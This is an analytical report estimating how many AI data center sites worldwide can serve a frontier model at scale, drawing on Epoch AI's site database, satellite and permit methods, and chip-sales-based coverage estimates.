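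*US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (Synergy Research Group, August 2026) puts the pipeline of future hyperscale data centers at 915, up from almost 800, but gives no new total for those already operating. The operators Synergy tracks added 224 data centers in 2025, and the same pace would bring the total to nearly 1,600 by the end of 2026. The 915 exclude many projects by other companies. *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (Synergy Research Group, 2026) puts the wider pipeline of large data centers at almost 1,500. *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* (Haranas, 2026) reports that more than 700 of those are in the United States, where seven hyperscale companies and 67 others are building.

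| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Map | 13,525 worldwide | Facilities, the campuses that contain them, planned projects and reserved land |
| Hispa | 6,561 in the US | Projects at every stage, about 3,500 of them operating |
| ABI Research | 2,396 in the US | Operating data centers |
| Synergy Research Group | 1,360 worldwide | Large data centers of hyperscale companies, owned or leased |
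| Epoch AI | 99 worldwide | AI data centers, mostly from 2024 or later |

### Why a hyperscale data center may have few AI chips

Synergy chooses which data centers to list by who runs them, not by what is inside. The 21 companies include some of the largest in search, social media, e-commerce and gaming, and much of their work runs on ordinary processors and storage.

Many of the buildings were also designed before modern AI chips existed. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) notes that the number of hyperscale data centers had doubled in five years, so about 570 existed at the end of 2019, before even the A100 was released. If few have closed, those 570 make up about two fifths of the 1,360.

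Companies can convert old buildings, though. Measured AI describes how Meta emptied five production data centers in 2023 to assemble a cluster of 129,000 H100s. Newer chips are harder to fit into old buildings because they need liquid cooling. In older halls with no water supply for this, Meta puts four cooling racks beside every two racks of GPUs, so most of the floor space goes to cooling. Buildings that look ordinary from outside can also hold AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a standard AWS building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

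Even at a known AI site, some of the capacity may serve other purposes. Google's Ohio data centers also run Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. SemiAnalysis estimates that they have over a gigawatt of capacity, about 500 megawatts of it for AI. The three Google sites that Epoch AI lists there total 773 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI generally estimates the number of chips from power. The two estimates may refer to different dates, but if 500 megawatts is right, Google's H100e in central Ohio could be about a third lower than Epoch AI's estimate.

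Size and power are also poor guides to AI capacity. In the data that Globaia republished, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, and CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, each have computing capacity equivalent to about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e). Alibaba's site has six buildings and 169 megawatts of IT power, while CoreWeave's has one building and 28 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced speed for the Chinese market, and that CoreWeave uses B300s.

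### What the companies disclose

Microsoft gives the most direct figures. In July 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that it had over 400 data centers across 70 regions, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Microsoft added 88 more in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, which would make nearly 500 if none closed. Nadella did not define a data center in those remarks. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Rides 'AI Infrastructure Wave' as Cloud Services Demand Jumps* called them 400 "sites", but there would be fewer sites than data centers if several share a campus.

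In the last quarter of that year, Microsoft opened 31 of the 88 and added about a gigawatt of capacity. If all the new capacity was in the new data centers, they averaged 32 megawatts each. A facility of that size full of GB200 racks would have about 28,000 H100e, well above the service-scale cut-off. But Microsoft did not disclose how much of the gigawatt was for AI or how it was divided among the data centers. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 megawatts of IT power, so the average could reflect one or two huge sites and many small ones.

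Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists 124 zones in 39 regions in *Regions and Availability Zones*. Each zone has at least one data center, so AWS must have at least 124, but the zone count doesn't give a maximum. Regions also cover a much larger area than Epoch AI's sites. AWS has assigned a new zone in Maryland to its Northern Virginia region, and Converge Digest's *AWS to Launch Maryland Availability Zone* puts it within 100 km of the region's other zones. One region could therefore contain several of Epoch AI's sites, or none.

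Google and Meta disclose more about individual locations. Google reports energy efficiency and water use separately for its New Albany and Columbus data centers, although its older company page treats them as one location. Meta reports that New Albany used 521,217 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 59 megawatts. This figure helps check the site's size, but it covers Instagram, WhatsApp and advertising as well as AI, and it predates nearly all of Prometheus. Some of the best public evidence on Oracle's chips in Abilene comes from the developer Crusoe, which gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report.

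None of the company-wide counts includes the number of AI chips at each place. Multiplying the number of Microsoft's data centers or Amazon's zones by a typical chip count would only produce a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows what is typical.

### The most useful unit

The counts of service-scale and very large sites below use Epoch AI's definition of a site, mainly because Epoch AI publishes chip estimates for individual sites. The definition also usually treats different owners' chips as separate sites, so it is possible to ask who controls each one. Region and hyperscale counts have neither advantage. Counting buildings would work almost as well where Epoch AI has a detailed timeline, but Epoch AI often has to infer the chips in each building from its opening date and cooling equipment.

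Epoch AI's unit tends to give a low number of facilities, since a site with 18 buildings counts as one. It is also too coarse for counting sites that can run a single copy of a model, because one colocation building may contain suitable servers from several owners.

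## How large AI sites are found and measured

Epoch AI's site database replaced an earlier catalogue that relied mainly on what owners chose to announce. Before that catalogue, no comprehensive public list of AI systems existed. The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, depends on owners volunteering to run a test of 64-bit arithmetic. AI models use much lower precision, and cloud companies have little reason to run the test on chips that paying customers could be using.

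### The catalogue of 500 systems

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and two colleagues described the catalogue in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April 2025. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time from 2019 to early 2025, and found more than 20,000 web pages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract about 2,500 possible systems from these pages, then checked the systems by hand. They added systems from the Top500, papers on AI models and Chinese-language searches. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time.

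This produced about 500 systems at fewer than 500 sites, because a cluster gets a new entry whenever an upgrade raises its performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips (Epoch AI, *GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025). The full file had 825 entries, including planned systems and possible duplicates, and the researchers kept 470 of them for their analysis of owners and countries.

Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's first Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, a power need of about 300 megawatts and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest known public-sector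 system, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

The catalogue covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage was uneven. It included between 20 and 37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia made for China. It had 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their systems than companies do, so the true company share in 2025 was probably above 80%. The country shares of 75% and 15% are harder to judge. An outside estimate of China's total capacity suggests that the catalogue covered 10 to 20% of it, about the same as for the world, which makes those shares plausible. But Pilz and his colleagues warned that adding a single system could noticeably change the distribution, because the data covered so little of the total.

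Epoch AI has since deprecated the catalogue and directs readers to its AI Data Centers database, which began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes independent verification as the main improvement, because satellite images and permits can show whether a company has built what it announced.

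### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers start from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. *The New York Times*, for example, alerted them to new Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only that the sites were in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the area for large stretches of freshly cleared land. On one, they saw buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in New Albany.

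From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies data centers by a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the building, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Generators and cooling units are both box-shaped, but generators have no fans. Analysts need images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less to count the fans. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, but frequent enough to show when builders clear land and put up roofs.

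These signs are less reliable outside the United States. Substations may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and they often are in China. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in all countries. The method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller data centers may occupy ordinary city buildings.

Permits provide some of the missing information. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators usually burn diesel, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak demand, so the total capacity is a useful estimate of the site's power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have too little backup to run at full load. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. How much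 of this is online varies by local government and even more by country.

### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships it found in the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

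IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

A building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard rule. The two figures match closely, but the comparison checks only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at just 79 megawatts, less than two fifths of what its towers can apparently cool. Spare towers might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

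Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They more cautiously say that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the real figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

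In late 2024, before the database existed, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to work out the type and number of chips or the power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show chips but defends their use for broad capacity estimates and for checking construction claims. Its report was written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's project, so it is not entirely independent. Power estimates from images have held up fairly well, but information about the type of chip usually has to come from other sources.

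### From power to chips

When a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI calculates the power from them and trusts the result more than the cooling model. For most sites it has to go the other way:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the computing equipment around the chips. The researchers base the chip type on what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. They therefore assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7.

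The choice of chip can matter more than the power estimate. Every building at Google's Omaha site has the same IT power, but Epoch AI expects the last one to have ten times the computing capacity of the first.

| Building at Google Omaha | Opening | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
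| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Revisions to the database show how uncertain this step is. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* once estimated the first two Omaha buildings at a combined 108,000 H100e, and the current estimate is 88,000 for the same 158 megawatts. The change was larger for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records as cut from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026. The researchers had replaced most of the Huawei chips in their estimate with slower ones, while their power estimate fell by only 1%. The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, so the error in a site's H100e can be considerably larger.

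Epoch AI uses its site data to estimate how many chips xAI and Amazon own, which also creates a risk of circular reasoning. To avoid this, it uses only ownership data that does not come from the sites.

### One site worked through

The Stargate site in Abilene, for which Crusoe disclosed power and chip numbers, has eight nearly identical buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building about 127,000 H100e. The underlying chip count is 50,400 B200s per building, at 1.2 kilowatts each, and the two overheads together multiply the power by 1.74:

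IT power = 50,400 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 ≈ 105 MW

computing capacity = 50,400 × 2.527 ≈ 127,000 H100e

At a peak PUE of 1.4, this matches the 147 megawatts of facility power that Epoch AI settled on after comparing its six sources. Even at this well-documented site, the highest of the six figures is 37% above the lowest.

Oracle provided a better check in September 2026, when it told investors that it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. This was 2% below the calculation, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate to match. Few sites have such good evidence. If the researchers had only a cooling estimate of 103 megawatts, the 80% range would be 74 to 144 megawatts per building, or 91,000 to 178,000 H100e, even if they knew the chip type for certain.

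The formulas fit the newer buildings less well. Epoch AI assumes that the other six buildings each hold 50,400 B300s and have the same 103 megawatts as the first two. But Nvidia rates the B300 at 1.4 kilowatts, so by the same formula 50,400 of them would need about 123 megawatts. If each building holds only as many B300s as 103 megawatts can power by that formula, the site has about 900,000 H100e instead of the listed 1,019,000. Alternatively, the chips may need less power than their rating. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, the company's own figures are 210 megawatts for 110,000 GB200s and 220 megawatts for the same number of GB300s, an increase of only 5%.

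Epoch AI also has to judge when a building starts operating. In September 2025 an image of Abilene showed neatly parked cars around Building 1 and construction trucks around Building 2, so Epoch AI counted only the first as operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but a month later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running, which is the capacity of two buildings, so Epoch AI waited until late May to count them. It counts the last two buildings, which make up a quarter of the site's listed capacity, from November 1 because Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked seven months before it opened. Oracle has given no date for either of the last two.

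### Checks and failures

At Colossus 2, Epoch AI could compare a satellite estimate with a company filing. In September 2025 its researchers counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, according to *Colossus 2*. SpaceX's filing for its public share sale later described a first cluster with about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone, and puts the total at 239 megawatts with the other computing equipment. The chiller estimate was about 16% lower, which is within the usual error, and workers may have added chillers between the image and the cluster's start in October.

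Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was much less accurate. The researchers got 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for the space they take up. They noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mix-up that doubled the estimate for an ordinary building would be harder to spot.

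The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling equipment is hidden, so estimates for them must come from permits, company statements and chip counts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but for now it makes Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, harder to check from images.

Some errors show up only when later evidence arrives. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest site, with 760,000 H100e in late May. Prometheus was not in the top five of Epoch AI's November 27 ranking, where the fifth site had 637,000 H100e. Epoch AI must have cut its estimate for Prometheus by at least 16%, even though Meta was still adding buildings there.

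### The largest sites

On November 30, 2026, the database covered 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. The five largest sites have 28% of the IT power capacity.

| Site | Location | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
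| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by H100e, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt than Nvidia's recent ones. The H100e estimates for Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are too uncertain to show which site is larger by that measure.

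The ranking can change within days. On November 27, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Within three days it raised the figure to 1,246 megawatts, about half of the increase it had projected by February 2027, when it expected the site to reach 1,531 megawatts. Prometheus returned to the top five in the same three days, when Epoch AI added that site's latest eight buildings.

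The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The computing trend is continuing, as the current record is nearly 15 times the 100,000 H100e with which Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024, or 3.9 doublings in 27 months. The two trends imply that computing per megawatt at the record sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, mostly because of newer chips. The nine-month doubling in the older catalogue is not directly comparable, because that catalogue used 16-bit speeds and followed the ten leading systems, not just the record holder.

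### Sites still under construction

The 99 sites include some with no working AI chips, because Epoch AI adds a planned data center once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. In the Epoch AI data from June 2026, 17 of 56 sites had no computing capacity yet. Of the seven Stargate sites in the United States, only Abilene was running. The Epoch AI file also had a test entry that duplicated Google Omaha, which would inflate a count of names.

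A ranking by planned power is quite different. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Fairwater Wisconsin first, with 2,263 megawatts in 2028, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925, Stargate New Mexico with 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion with 1,632. Stargate New Mexico and Hyperion were both at zero megawatts in June.

Plans can change after construction starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene and that the town of Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, banned future data centers. In June, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to open in mid-November with 990,000 H100e. That would have made it the third-largest in the world, but it did not appear in the top five at the end of the month.

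Large AI sites tend to reach forecast power levels months late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later figures imply that New Carlisle passed that level around March instead of January, Colossus 2 around June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were probably still below 1 gigawatt at the end of November, since multiplying their IT power by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 950 and 890 megawatts of facility power. Epoch AI's forecast of computing capacity at the largest site was much more accurate. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e during 2026, and the site reached nearly 1.5 million.

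Only operating capacity counts toward how many places can run a model today. Forecasts of a site's final size are still useful for planning, but forecast opening dates have been a few months too early, even at sites where construction was well advanced.

### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI measures coverage by computing capacity:

coverage = H100e at the listed sites ÷ H100e worldwide

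Epoch AI bases its worldwide figure on its estimates of chip sales. At the launch in November 2025, the 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a share Epoch AI gave as roughly 15%.

| Date | Sites | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| August 4, 2026 | 75 | not given |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| November 30, 2026 | 99 | not given |
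| December 3, 2026 | not given | 46% |

The database added thirteen sites between mid-September and the end of November, but its share rose by only two percentage points because companies were also installing chips at sites it didn't cover. The August count comes from Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a map of the sites.

The December estimate has a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. At the low end, the database misses more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and at the high end about a fifth. Any world total extrapolated from the listed sites is therefore very uncertain.

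Epoch AI's database is likely to be far more complete for very large sites than for those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI says that obscure or smaller ones are easy to miss. In the United States, the database generally includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold abroad. A hundred megawatts of GB200 racks amounts to about 120,000 H100e, which is above the cut-off for a very large site, while a service-scale site with the latest chips can need as little as 10 megawatts. Sites in the smaller range can also be single buildings or rented halls that people have little reason to photograph.

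Even for the sites it lists, the database is missing some chip owners and users. When it had 96 sites, Epoch AI named a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and marked some of those names as speculative.

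## How many sites can serve a frontier model at scale

About 400 sites worldwide had at least 10,000 H100e in early December 2026, and about 80 of those had at least 100,000. Around seven had more than 500,000. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the first two figures depend on assumptions about sites that nobody has listed. The true number of service-scale sites could plausibly be between 150 and 800.

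### Counting the listed sites

Epoch AI listed 99 sites on November 30, 2026. This count uses individual capacity figures for 68 of them and infers the rest from the total. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's data for the start of September, which Globaia republished. Of the 55 sites with the smallest planned capacity in that file, 51 were operating. All 51 had more than 10,000 H100e, and 31 had more than 100,000. Epoch AI did not expect the other four to open until the end of December.

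Later updates moved one of these sites above the higher cut-off and another below it. Meta's site in Los Lunas, New Mexico, was 455 H100e short of 100,000 in September. It reached 134,000 in October, when Meta added about 13,600 B300s, according to Epoch AI's changelog. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Huawei's site in Horinger, China, from 117,000 to 81,000. It also added two Chinese sites to its data, with about 50,000 H100e each.

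Another eleven sites are clearly above 100,000. They include the five largest sites, as well as Google's sites at Columbus, New Albany and Omaha, and a site at Lake Mariner in New York State that serves Anthropic and has 293,000. Epoch AI gives 637,000 for Google's Pryor (North) site in Oklahoma. It also gives 473 megawatts of IT power for the data center company DayOne's site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which would mean more than 300,000 chips even if they were all H100s.

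That makes at least 64 listed sites above 10,000 H100e and 42 above 100,000. Together the 68 sites have about 14 million H100e. The whole database has about 16.5 million, assuming the same ratio as in September, when 13.9 million H100e used 13.3 gigawatts:

15,700 MW × 1,050 H100e per MW ≈ 16.5 million H100e

The remaining 31 sites therefore share about 2.5 million H100e. Several of them have probably not opened, since most of the Stargate sites and Meta's Hyperion still had zero H100e in June. If 15 or so are operating, they average about 170,000 H100e, and most would be very large sites. The best estimate for the database is then about 80 service-scale sites, about 55 of them very large. The estimate of very large sites can't be far off, because 2.5 million H100e is enough for at most 25 more sites of 100,000 H100e, which would bring the total to 67.

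Six listed sites, the five largest and Pryor (North), each have more than 500,000 H100e. DayOne's site may be a seventh, because it would need about 1,060 H100e per megawatt to reach that level, and GB200 racks provide more than that.

Errors in the estimates for individual sites should roughly cancel out in the count of very large sites. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Eight of the 42 very large sites have less than 140,000 H100e, so an error of that size could put them below the cut-off. Nine other sites have between 71,000 and 100,000 H100e, and a similar error in the other direction could put them above it. Only xAI's Atlanta site, with 11,470 H100e, is close to the lower cut-off.

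Opening dates are less reliable. Google's first building in eastern Kansas City still lacked four cooling fans in April, and the September data lists it as open from August 1, with 203,000 H100e, based on typical construction times. The opening dates for several of Meta's sites are also estimates. Large projects tend to run months late, so a few of the sites in the September count may not have opened until the autumn. By the end of November, such delays matter less for those sites, but the same uncertainty applies to newer ones.

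The count also goes out of date quickly. Of the 31 very large sites in the September file, 15 passed 100,000 H100e during the first eight months of 2026. Epoch AI's list of record holders begins in August 2024 with a Google site of about 80,000 H100e.

### The most that could be missing

Epoch AI's coverage estimate gives a limit on the number of unlisted sites. On December 3, Epoch AI put coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. If the listed sites have 16.5 million H100e, then:

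worldwide capacity = 16.5 million ÷ 0.46 ≈ 36 million H100e

unlisted capacity = 36 million − 16.5 million ≈ 19.4 million H100e

The number of unlisted sites of a given size or larger cannot exceed the capacity outside the database divided by that size. There can be at most 194 unlisted sites with 100,000 H100e or more, and at most 1,940 with 10,000 or more.

| | Coverage 79% | Coverage 46% | Coverage 30% |
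|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capacity (H100e) | 21 million | 36 million | 55 million |
| Unlisted capacity (H100e) | 4.4 million | 19.4 million | 38.5 million |
| Most unlisted sites above 10,000 | 440 | 1,940 | 3,850 |
| Most unlisted sites above 100,000 | 44 | 194 | 385 |
| Most unlisted sites above 500,000 | 8 | 38 | 77 |

Only one of these limits could be reached at a time. If 194 unlisted sites had 100,000 H100e each, no capacity would be left for smaller sites. The limits are also far above any likely number of sites, since reaching one would require every unlisted site to be exactly at the cut-off.

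The worldwide figure of 36 million agrees fairly well with chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times a year, the rate Li found, it would have reached about 38 million by early September 2026. Chips sold by then should have been running by early December. Epoch AI's mid-September estimate of 44% coverage implies a similar worldwide total of 32 million H100e, 18 million of them unlisted.

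To calculate the database's share of world capacity, both figures must have the same date, because the database and the world's stock of chips are growing at different speeds. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's listed sites had about 12 million H100e in July and covered 27% of the world's capacity. These figures would imply 44 million H100e worldwide, well above the September figure. The 27% was probably a spring estimate that Epoch AI had not yet updated.

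### A best estimate for the unlisted sites

The simplest way to replace the limit with an estimate is to assume that unlisted sites are like the listed ones. Dividing the listed counts by 46% then gives about 170 service-scale sites and 120 very large ones. But the database over-represents large sites, so this method overcounts very large sites and undercounts small ones.

The sites Epoch AI has added to its database suggest that those still missing are smaller than those already listed. The 13 sites in the first version averaged 192,000 H100 equivalents in November 2025. By September 2026 the average had fallen to 162,000, even though the capacity of the largest site had been doubling every seven months.

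A more realistic assumption is that sites become rarer in proportion to their size, so that sites ten times as large are a tenth as common. Many quantities, including city populations, follow this kind of rule. The listed sites also follow it in the range where the database is most complete. At least 42 have more than 100,000 H100e, and about half as many have more than 200,000. The rule is less certain below 100,000, where the database is too incomplete to test it.

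The calculation also needs a smallest and a largest size. Suppose the unlisted capacity is at sites of between 1,000 and 300,000 H100e. Anything smaller than that is a few racks, and anything larger would need about 250 megawatts even with GB200 racks, which is hard to overlook. Then:

unlisted sites above size s = K × (1/s − 1/300,000)

K = unlisted capacity ÷ ln(300) ≈ 3.4 million

This estimate gives about 330 unlisted sites with at least 10,000 H100e, of which about 23 have at least 100,000. The unlisted sites between those two cut-offs would average about 26,000 H100e. About 40% of the unlisted capacity would be at sites with less than 10,000 H100e, which do not count as service-scale.

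| Cut-off (H100e) | Listed | Unlisted | Worldwide | Worldwide if coverage is 79% | Worldwide if coverage is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 80 | about 330 | about 400 | 150 | 730 |
| 100,000 | about 55 | about 23 | about 80 | 60 | 100 |

At the lower cut-off, the result depends more on coverage than on how quickly sites become rarer as their size increases. If sites ten times as large were a third as common instead of a tenth, there would be about 310 unlisted service-scale sites. If they were a thirtieth as common, there would be about 220, because more of the capacity would be at sites too small to count. The number of unlisted very large sites changes much more in proportion, to 50 in the first case and 6 in the second.

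The estimate also depends on the assumed minimum site size. The worldwide number of service-scale sites would rise to about 630 if no unlisted chips were at sites below 10,000 H100e, and fall to about 310 if sites as small as 100 H100e held their full share of those chips. Chip sales to universities and ordinary companies make the first assumption unlikely, but little evidence supports any particular minimum.

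The ends of the coverage interval are probably less likely than they look in the table. The interval is calculated as if the listed sites had exactly 16.5 million H100e and all the error were in the world total, but sales estimates are too precise for the total to be that far off. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000. Estimates for Google's chips are less certain, with an interval of 184,000 to 443,000 for the TPU v5e in the same quarter. But Nvidia supplies most of the world's capacity, so an error large enough to turn 36 million into 55 million seems unlikely.

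Much of the uncertainty about coverage must therefore come from the listed sites, whose chips Epoch AI often has to infer. If the world total is fixed at 36 million H100e, the coverage interval implies 7.5 to 25 million unlisted H100e and about 200 to 500 service-scale sites. The range of 150 to 800 is wider because it also allows for errors in the world total and in the assumed sizes. For very large sites, a reasonable range is 50 to 150.

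There is little reason to add unlisted sites to the count of those above 500,000 H100e. A site that large would need more than 400 megawatts of IT power with GB200 racks, and Epoch AI has found only a handful of that size. The count could still be as low as five if Pryor (North) has fewer chips than estimated, or as high as ten if DayOne's site qualifies and a few others are unlisted.

### Chips that are not running

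Coverage compares listed sites with chips sold, but chips that haven't been installed yet can't serve users. Epoch AI's world total appears to allow for this already. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of its June analysis, gives 20.2 million H100e worldwide for March 31, 2026, almost exactly what companies had bought by the end of 2025. This matches the one-quarter delay between sale and use that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere.

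Of the assumptions about chip sales, the one-quarter delay before chips start operating could change the estimate most. It may be too short, since buyers sometimes wait for buildings or power. If the delay were two quarters, about 28 million H100e would be in operation worldwide instead of 36 million, and unlisted capacity would fall by almost 40%. The estimate would then drop to about 280 service-scale sites and 70 very large ones.

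Some chips that Epoch AI counts as operating may also be idle. It lists a second building at Lake Mariner, leased to the Emirati company Core42, as running from the end of March. A drone video from May 8 showed no movement in the building's cooling fans. Without that building, the site would have about 20,000 H100e instead of 72,000.

Retired chips affect the estimate much less. In Epoch AI's data, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, mostly from Nvidia and Google. That is less than 5% of the current world total, because sales have grown quickly and newer chips are much faster. Even if owners had scrapped all the 2022 and 2023 chips, the estimate would fall by only about 25 service-scale sites.

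### Large sites that nobody has listed

The estimate of 23 unlisted very large sites could be too low, because the database's known gaps, such as AI chips in older data centers and in Amazon's standard buildings, affect large sites as well as small ones.

A lot of capacity can go unlisted in the database for months. In its June analysis, Epoch AI counted 5.2 million H100e operating on March 31, but the figure for April 1 in the September data is 9.1 million. Part of the increase is artificial because, as Globaia's *The Build-out* explains, its monthly figures fill the gaps between observations with straight lines, so a site can appear to have chips before it opens. This accounts for about 0.8 million H100e at the 55 smaller sites alone. At most, about 3 million H100e were running in March but missing from the June figures.

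Epoch AI added about 30 sites between the two versions. If those sites account for the full difference of 3 million H100e, they averaged around 100,000 each, which would make many of them very large. Revisions to sites already listed probably explain some of the difference, so the true average was lower. But Epoch AI started with the biggest sites and was still finding sizable ones well after that. Another 50 very large sites that it hasn't listed would not be surprising.

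### Shared sites

When several companies use one location, the number of sites depends on how Epoch AI divides it. QTS has 15 finished or planned buildings in Sandston, Virginia, near Richmond. Epoch AI counts them as three sites about a kilometer apart, with 243,000, 183,000 and 175,000 H100e, and does not name a chip owner for any of them. Because QTS appears to run all three, Epoch AI's definition would also allow counting them as one site with about 600,000 H100e, which would add one to the number of sites above 500,000.

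Core42 and Anthropic have separate entries at Lake Mariner, so one campus counts as two service-scale sites. Combining entries like these would remove only a few sites from the total.

Sharing could have a larger effect on the count of unlisted sites. A colocation building with five tenants, each with 8,000 H100e, has 40,000 H100e. It counts as one service-scale site if sites are counted by facility operator, but as none if they are counted by chip owner. Many of the estimated 330 unlisted service-scale sites could be buildings like this. No single tenant could serve a frontier model to a large number of users from such a building, but a lab that rented from all five could.

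### Chips doing other work

Many of these sites do not serve frontier models now. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.6 million H100e, or 18% of all the AI capacity sold by then. This share includes rented chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes what developers use from what they own. The total excludes Google and Meta, which also use their chips for advertising.

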